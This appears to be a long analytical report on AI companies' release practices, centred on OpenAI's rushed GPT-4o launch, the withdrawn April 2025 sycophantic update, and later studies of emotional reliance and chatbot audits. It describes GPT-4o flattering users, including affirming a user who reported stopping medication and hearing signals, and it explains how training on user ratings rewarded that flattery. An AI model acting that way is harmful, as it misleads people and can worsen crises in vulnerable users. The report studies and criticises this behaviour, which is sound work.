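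Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers carry on despite the hazards because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. His account is first-hand support for the race that economists model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

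David Robinson's complaint relates more closely to social effects. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, so he knew better than most people what the company tested before releases. In an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026, he said that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

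Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI might not disagree, since trial and error fairly describes iterative deployment, but Robinson objects that the method no longer suits the technology. He wants companies to release their most advanced models only after "careful, time-consuming planning" and with several layers of protection, according to Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026). The nuclear comparison suggests that he mainly has severe accidents in mind, but a launch schedule too tight for careful safety testing would also be too tight for a trial lasting a school term. In an interview about his resignation, Robinson described the problem as a broken culture, according to Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson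 warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Such a culture could have commercial causes, but it could also come from habit or from confidence gained by getting away with risks before.

| Person | Form of the statement | Main complaint | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretchen Krueger | Press interview | Warnings about vulnerable users went unheeded | Social effects |
| Rosie Campbell | Sworn testimony | Products took over and safety teams eroded | Safety in general |
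| Jan Leike | Social media posts | Products came before safety research | Extreme risk |
| Jacob Coxon | Social media posts | Companies race despite knowing the hazards | Extreme risk |
| David Robinson | Essay and radio interview | Launches leave too little room for care | Mostly severe accidents |

Only Krueger's complaint is mainly about social effects. The other accounts are better evidence that launches put pressure on careful work of any kind, and critics overstate them by citing them as proof that companies ignored effects on loneliness or learning. Research on social effects had fewer defenders inside the company than research on catastrophe.

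Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected in March 2025 that the company's statement on safety and alignment favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Slow social effects, such as pupils learning less, could almost never meet that standard.

### How far to trust these accounts

Witnesses in Musk v. OpenAI testified under oath, so they risked prosecution if they lied, and they faced questions from hostile lawyers. Neither was true of the people who posted on social media or spoke to reporters, or, in most cases, of the lawyers who wrote the complaints against OpenAI. Those complaints set out what the lawyers hope to prove. An oath makes deliberate lies less likely, but witnesses may still not know about decisions they took no part in. A former researcher, for example, can testify that a review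 came late without knowing why executives let that happen.

These sources have different motives. Plaintiffs want damages, attorneys general usually have to win elections, and former employees may want to justify leaving. Some also work for competitors. OpenAI noted that some of the twelve former employees who filed a brief in Musk's case in April 2025 had since joined Anthropic. But one of the twelve, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he had more to lose than to gain by taking part. Other employees spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Speaking out can be risky, which is a reason to take those who do it seriously. OpenAI's executives have reason to defend the company, so their admissions, such as Turley's account of tracking usage, deserve particular weight.

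Selection bias is a bigger problem with these accounts than dishonesty. Employees who think a launch was careful enough seldom resign or write essays about it, and users whom a chatbot has helped do not sue. The accounts can therefore establish that something happened, but not how often. They also come overwhelmingly from OpenAI, which had the first popular chatbot, a public fight over its board and a lawsuit from a co-founder, all of which exposed internal disputes. The shortage of similar testimony about Google or Meta may mean that they were more careful, or just that their staff have kept quiet.

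The accounts are also less independent than their number suggests. The attorneys general rely partly on whistleblowers, and they cite the same unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research that Leike complained about. Eight complaints that share lawyers and passages should count as roughly one source.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. These messages were written at the time, so they are not affected by hindsight, and they are direct evidence that competition influenced how managers judged a change made partly for users' wellbeing.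 They are not evidence that anyone cancelled a study to meet a deadline, and none of the employees or witnesses describes a manager cancelling research on social effects for that reason. Their accounts mostly describe research that nobody had started.

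## How OpenAI released GPT-4o and its April 2025 update

Of the cases on record, the launch of GPT-4o comes closest to showing a deadline cutting an assessment short. OpenAI launched the model, which many of the lawsuits against the company concern, in May 2024 after hurried safety tests. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. Nobody has blamed this second failure on a lack of time. OpenAI ran its usual tests, but none measured flattery, and the company released the update even though some of its own testers had noticed a problem.

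### The launch of May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that the company wanted to draw attention away from Google, according to current and former employees and others familiar with its operations. One source said that safety teams had nine days for their work, worked days of 20 hours or more, and pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

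A Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, gives a similar account from three other unnamed people. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun, and one of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

These tests belonged to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for preventing catastrophes, which OpenAI defined as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. The framework covered cyberattacks, biological and other such weapons, the model's ability to act on its own, and persuasion. The episode shows that a launch date could shorten even the tests that OpenAI had publicly committed to. It is only indirect evidence about social effects, because the framework did not cover learning or loneliness.

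OpenAI denied that it had cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

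The fallback plan was a real safeguard because a bad test result could have changed what OpenAI launched, even if it didn't change the launch date. But the plan depended on having the results in time. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its tests by launch day and relied on a preliminary judgement that the model was safe.

Persuasion was the part of the framework closest to a social effect, and OpenAI tested it on people. Researchers compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, measuring how far each changed people's political opinions. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model was no more persuasive than the writers overall but did better in three cases out of twelve, which put it just inside the "medium" risk category. For the voice version, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and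 questioned them again a week later. Conversations with the model shifted opinions about 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI could also use surveys like these to measure loneliness.

After the launch, a safety researcher told colleagues that the persuasion risk might really be "high", a level at which OpenAI had promised not to release a model. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. The second argument is weaker, because people seldom report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief.

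OpenAI held some features back, releasing GPT-4o's voice later than its text, and outside testers kept examining the model until late June. During early testing, some people spoke to it as if they had formed a bond, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks seemed harmless but warranted further investigation. It suggested that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. OpenAI published these observations in August 2024, almost three months after it released the text version. By then it had identified emotional reliance as a possible social effect but had not yet measured it.

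### The year between the two releases

An OpenAI spokesperson promised in 2024 that the company would allow more time for preparedness tests in future, but the evidence suggests it did not. In September 2024 OpenAI launched o1, a model designed for harder reasoning problems, although some employees thought it was not consistent or safe enough. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted it out quickly to impress investors. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that o1 had gone through rigorous evaluations. In April 2025, eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now got "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly (2025). They had been given six months to test GPT-4, and discovered some worrying abilities only after two months.

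That same month OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it would test for under the framework before a release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was "chasing revenues with minimal regard for societal impact" (Fortune, 2025). An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change, saying that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and that OpenAI could deal with misuse through its terms of service. Keeping the category would probably not have prevented the release of a flattering model ten days later, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds, and a flattering model affirms what they already believe.

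### How training came to favour flattery

For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to the signals that score the model's answers in training. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update included other changes too, such as better use of memory, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

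A made-up example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Training would then push the model towards flattery on similar questions, although nobody had asked for flattery or changed the main signal. In this example, the flattering answer scores higher once user ratings make up more than three eighths of the total. Engineers could therefore raise the weight several times without seeing any harm, then pass that threshold with one more small increase.

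OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before the April update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes how the company used these preferences to make GPT-4o popular. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and recorded which one they preferred. Versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they were very popular. One person who had worked on the model described the rise in daily users as a "wow" bump. Schechner and colleagues report that engineers therefore kept using the choices in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

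Researchers outside the company also knew of the danger. One had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. A study Anthropic published in 2023 found that models trained on human feedback were easily swayed and gave answers that matched users' beliefs, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a deeplearning.ai article. OpenAI's own Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune noted.

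### What the checks before release found

Engineers produced many candidate versions of the update, narrowed them down to a handful, and tried those on a small share of users. Employees called the winner HH.

| Check | Result for HH | Why it did not catch or stop the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, including on behaviour | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Among the highest-scoring candidates | These tests looked mainly for harm by malicious users |
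| A/B test | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily | Flattery can raise both measures |
| Expert spot checks | Some testers felt that something was off | Problems of personality did not formally block a launch |

The A/B test was also a poor safeguard because it repeated the standard used in training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that users liked, and then tested whether users liked its answers, so neither step would catch a fault that users enjoyed. An independent check would have had to measure something else, such as whether the chatbot told people when they were wrong.

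Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own but had not finished it, so the difficulty of measuring social effects is no excuse here. Anthropic's evaluation tests only a model's answers, but it could have shown that HH was unusually likely to agree with users. Having a test does not eliminate sycophancy, however. When Anthropic examined several of its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, all of them showed some sycophancy, according to a summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev.

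OpenAI and its employees give different accounts of the testers' warning. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally without recording it as an objection. If the employees are right, the decision to release the update is harder to defend, because the people responsible for the model's personality had correctly identified the fault.

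By its own account, OpenAI considered withholding an update with good test results because of a few subjective impressions, but launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to override the spot checks because of the automated tests and A/B results. He is right about the A/B test. But the offline tests had not really contradicted the testers, since they measured skills such as mathematics and coding, where good scores are no evidence that a model doesn't flatter users, and not what the testers were worried about.

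### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing HH, its update to GPT-4o, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were more dangerous. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, ChatGPT praised a user for "speaking your truth" after the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

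Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who compared the old and new prompts said the old one had told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe". That wording may have made the flattery worse, but OpenAI did not consider the new prompt a sufficient fix. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

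Iterative deployment worked in one respect. Wide use exposed excessive flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company corrected it within days. But this depended on the flattery being ridiculous enough for people to share examples online. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and those who enjoyed the flattery had no reason to complain.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

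OpenAI had also received an earlier warning. In March, Altman and other leaders got a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails had alerted the company to the behaviour. OpenAI still released the update, HH, the following month. A company can learn from use only if someone considers reports like these when deciding on the next release, and nobody seems to have done so in time.

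### The promises and what became of them

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. In a longer account on 2 May, it said it would also change its release process by testing for sycophancy before launches, giving spot checks more influence, sometimes letting volunteers try a model early, and announcing even small updates along with their known limits. Most importantly, it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good.

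For the first few months, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was doing any of this. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

The evidence has improved since then and mostly favours OpenAI on testing, because the company could publish figures on sycophancy only by building tests for it. Çıtak (2025) reported that GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, with four optional personalities. By OpenAI's own measurements, the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%. *Egy korszak véget ér*, from the Hungarian news site PCWPlus, reported that in early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

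OpenAI took longer to publish tests for emotional reliance, which it had set aside for further study in August 2024. It launched GPT-5 while it was still developing better tests for mental and emotional distress. It updated the model on 3 October 2025 after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, and three weeks later published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the two versions. The new sets of test questions included one on emotional reliance. OpenAI reported that the update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. According to ai-productivity.pages.dev, the system card for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, also includes tests of mental health conversations.

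The promise to block launches over behaviour is harder to check, because companies rarely announce what they decide not to release. The best evidence that OpenAI meant it is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over dishonesty towards users, which is a fault of behaviour rather than a catastrophic ability.

Outside tests of OpenAI's newer products have had mixed results. In October 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A year later Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These findings are compatible, since a chatbot can be safer than its predecessor and still not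 safe enough for children. On flattery, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but they are too few to settle the question.

### The complaints about GPT-5 and the Code Orange memo

Many users disliked GPT-5, the safer model. They found it cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o without warning, which Platformer linked to a very large user backlash. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, also lists tight usage limits and a faulty router (the software that decides which version of the model answers a question) as reasons for the anger. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back.

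By mid-October 2025, Altman was saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Turley sent his "Code Orange" message, which set a target of 5% more daily users, the same month. His complaint that the safer version was not connecting with users shows that OpenAI's leaders saw the reception of a model that validated people less as a competitive problem.

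This doesn't mean they wanted to make people dependent. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. They often are, but a pupil who comes back for praise adds as much to the count of daily users as one who comes back for clear explanations, and a company can meet a target of 5% more daily users with either.

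In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini 3 model (Goldman, 2025). He told staff to set side projects aside for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He also wanted OpenAI to top LM Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two models' answers, according to *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* (Tangermann).

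The instruction is hard to reconcile with the promise to put long-term satisfaction first. But OpenAI's position had changed since April. Schechner and colleagues write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training, and by then it had tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance that it had lacked in April. Rewarding popularity is less dangerous when a separate test can catch the resulting flattery. The tests had been in use for only a few months, though, and may not have been good enough.

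OpenAI also tried to give users warmth without flattery, since a chatbot can be friendly and still tell people they are wrong. It considered how much people liked GPT-4o's conversational style when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was. Fortune (2026) reported these changes when GPT-4o's admirers were begging Altman not to retire it for good. ChatGPT still missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The shortfall may have had little to do with the safer model, since OpenAI's rivals were improving at the same time.

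### What can be concluded from one case

OpenAI assessed the April update with four kinds of check before releasing it, and one of them picked up the problem. But no finding about flattery could have stopped the launch, so the critics' narrower claim fits better than the claim that OpenAI did no assessment.

The case also gives some support to the claim about commercial incentives, though not in the way critics usually mean. In May 2024 competition with Google apparently fixed the release date, and testing had to fit the time available. Nobody has described a deadline or a rival's launch behind the April 2025 update, a routine one that could probably have waited two weeks with little harm. Commercial incentives had their effect earlier, when OpenAI made the rate at which people return one of its main measures of success. By the time HH was ready, the company had precise figures on how much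 users liked it and only a few testers' impressions as evidence against releasing it. No employee has reported anyone arguing that revenue mattered more than users' wellbeing. A nonprofit that took users' approval as proof of usefulness could have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to count daily visits.

How often this happens is unknown. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025, but the public knows in detail how it decided on only one of them. Those details came out because the update failed so visibly that the company had to explain itself and reporters looked for witnesses. If managers had listened to the testers and dropped HH, probably nobody outside OpenAI would have heard of it. The public knows even less about such decisions at other companies.

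OpenAI has not published how often its testers had felt that a model was "off" and turned out to be wrong. Overruling them in April was an understandable error if they had raised such doubts about most updates and users came to no harm, but a reckless one if they had seldom raised them and were usually right.

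## What studies made after release found, and how late they came

Users noticed the flattery in the April 2025 update almost at once because it was obvious. Slower, rarer or more private effects take research to find, and developers did most of their research on them after chatbots already had a mass audience.

### The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional wellbeing

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's first study of how its chatbot affects people emotionally. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did the work in the autumn of 2024 and published it in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out.

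OpenAI first studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. It used software to label more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user asking for support or the chatbot using a pet name, so that nobody had to read them. In mid-November 2024, 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode answered a short survey. About two fifths were among its heaviest users, and the rest came from a random sample. Only a minority in either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend. When the researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users, most showed few emotional signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. A test that reports only averages, as A/B tests usually do, could easily miss this group.

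The researchers then recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, which 981 completed. Each participant got a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that used text only, a neutral and professional voice, or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal subjects (such as a treasured memory), impersonal ones (such as budgeting) or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

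After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether it caused either change. In a fuller report on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. Those with the engaging voice scored only about a tenth of a point lower on emotional dependence than those with text, on a five-point scale. People who discussed personal subjects were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who talked freely.

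Time spent with the chatbot predicted outcomes more consistently. People who used it more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less social contact. The link was modest, with differences in use accounting for about 5% of the variation in how much people's social contact changed.

### Why heavy use may not be the cause

The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the subject, but participants chose how long to talk, with individual averages ranging from one minute a day to almost 28. People who chose to talk longer may have differed in other ways, and those who socialised less at the start did use the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that cannot account for events during the month, such as a breakup, that could make someone both lonelier and more likely to use ChatGPT.

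Heavy use could still do harm by taking time away from friends. Loneliness could also lead people to use chatbots more, which could then make them lonelier. Researchers could test this by asking a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users to cut down for a few months.

The comparison between voice and text adjusts for how long people used the chatbot, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 minutes for people with text. Comparing people who used it for equally long therefore meant, in effect, matching typical voice users with unusually keen text users.

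Three fifths of the people recruited also did not finish the trial, and those who stayed may have had better experiences. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence about a month of light use, but it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, such as those in many of the lawsuits.

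One idea from the study was for ChatGPT to suggest a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. Although the evidence was limited, as the sceptics said, OpenAI could reasonably have introduced the reminder without proof that heavy use was harmful, because it would have been easy to add and to withdraw.

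### Counting people in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the first large-scale estimates of how many users might be at risk. Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 0.07% (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 0.15% (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The share whose conversations included explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent was also 0.15%. Some people fell into more than one category.

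OpenAI warned that the software behind these estimates makes mistakes, which matter more when a condition is rare. As an invented example, suppose that 500 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. The software flags 400 of them and misses 100, but it also wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500, an error rate of only 0.03%. The estimate would then be 700 people, or 0.07%, and more than two fifths of them would be false alarms. The possibility of such errors explains why OpenAI called its figures initial estimates. Even clinicians who judged the chatbot's answers in such conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

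Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because some users with psychosis would have had a crisis anyway. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need to compare, for example, similar users who had different versions of the model. OpenAI also took its sample after it had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default, so the figures do not measure how common such conversations were in the spring of 2025, when the flattery was worst.

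Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Reporters can speak to families and read long transcripts, so they can establish how serious a case was and what the chatbot wrote. But their count, like the number of lawsuits, is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate.

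When it published the estimates, OpenAI announced that its standard tests for future models would include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. On the new mental health test, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. The low score for the August version was to be expected, because OpenAI had built the test around cases that its models handled badly. But the test used only conversations and a marking scheme, so OpenAI could have written one before August.

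OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. The company had introduced parental controls in September 2025 and was then about to let adults name a trusted contact.

### What developers have learned about use and work

OpenAI published its main study of use, *How people use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in September 2025. About 70% of use on consumer accounts was unrelated to work, and that share had been growing. Only 1.9% of messages were about companionship or social and emotional matters. This is evidence against the idea that most people treat ChatGPT as a friend, but it does not measure how much those conversations matter to the people who have them.

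Anthropic has published more often. In February 2025 it started its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, to understand AI's economic effects "as early as possible". The March 2026 edition analysed a million conversations and other uses of Claude from one week in February. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same kinds of task. The longer-term users may have learned to use it better, but people who get poor results are also more likely to give up before six months.

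The latest edition, from June 2026, added a survey of users. Anthropic (2026) said it had previously lacked information about Claude's impact "outside of user sessions", which is where most social effects occur. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) reported that 93% of conversations produced something useful and that most users described gains in productivity and learning. Heavy users were optimistic about their jobs, though there was also concern about losing skills. People who use Claude a lot presumably find it helpful, so their answers are poor evidence of whether other people have lost work because of it.

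Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, partly fills that gap with 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. A graduate who never gets a job interview does not appear in any record of Claude's use, and may not know that AI played a part. The study cannot show how widespread the change is, because it covered only Anthropic's customers and had no comparison group.

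Anthropic has seen something similar in its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior posts make up a smaller share of the technical jobs the company advertises than they used to. By August 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing findings that could worry the public, though the same findings could also help it sell AI to employers who want to hire fewer people.

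OpenAI's record on publication is more disputed. WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the company had become more guarded about releasing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the ChatGPT usage study, had left in September. According to WIRED, he told colleagues that the economics team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI replied that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. If the report, which relied heavily on anonymous sources, is right, commercial interests affected what the public learned even when the research had a budget and staff.

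Researchers outside the AI companies had begun studying AI's effects on work much earlier. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced, in stages, an assistant built on an OpenAI model. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced gained the most. The employer began the rollout in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the researchers published their first results in April 2023.

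### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Most outsiders cannot see private conversations with chatbots, so *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed public posts. It covered 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to sort the posts by subject and tracked how common each subject was over time.

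Posts about everyday uses such as programming became less common, probably because people no longer thought them worth mentioning. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to rise around the time OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The release may have contributed, but OpenAI made other changes that spring, including adding a memory feature, and the researchers do not claim to have proved a cause.

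They also tested whether anyone could have spotted the trend as it happened. Their monitoring system uses only the posts available on each date and raises an alarm when a subject becomes clearly more common than before. It would have raised one about therapy on 29 October 2024. However, someone would first have had to choose therapy to watch, which is easier in hindsight. A version trained only on posts up to March 2023 never raised the alarm. OpenAI had reason to choose therapy, since its staff had worried about Replika's users in 2020.

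Dai and colleagues point out that October 2024 was months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. But OpenAI had mentioned emotional reliance as a possible risk that August, and by mid-November it was surveying users about it. An alarm in October would therefore have added little to what the company already suspected, though it might have strengthened the researchers' case when they proposed reminders to take a break.

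Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so people who post there are not typical chatbot users. Still, Dai and colleagues cite a study of conversations donated to researchers by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which also found that emotional use was increasing. Reddit posts also show what people care about better than message counts do. Emotional use accounted for only about 2% of messages, but it came up in at least 30% of the complaints when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025.

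### Audits of how chatbots behave

Other outsiders test the chatbots themselves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (April 2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had another AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Research assistants ran half of the conversations in the ordinary ChatGPT app, copying each message across by hand. The other half used the API, which lets programmers send messages to a model automatically.

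In the app, GPT-4o flattered users, escalated drama or reinforced delusions about three times as much as GPT-5. This independently supports OpenAI's account that the newer model was safer, although GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises, but less good at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

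The differences between the app and the API are more troubling for anyone who relies on automated tests. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A pre-release evaluation may therefore describe neither the product people get nor the one they use a few months later. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access method (app or API), and its two human graders often disagreed, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact figures.

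*ImpactBench* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) is far larger. It tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations with teenagers and adults, using 809 measures of good or bad behaviour. With homework, for example, guiding a pupil towards a solution counts as good, and doing the task without explaining it counts as bad. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for bad behaviour.

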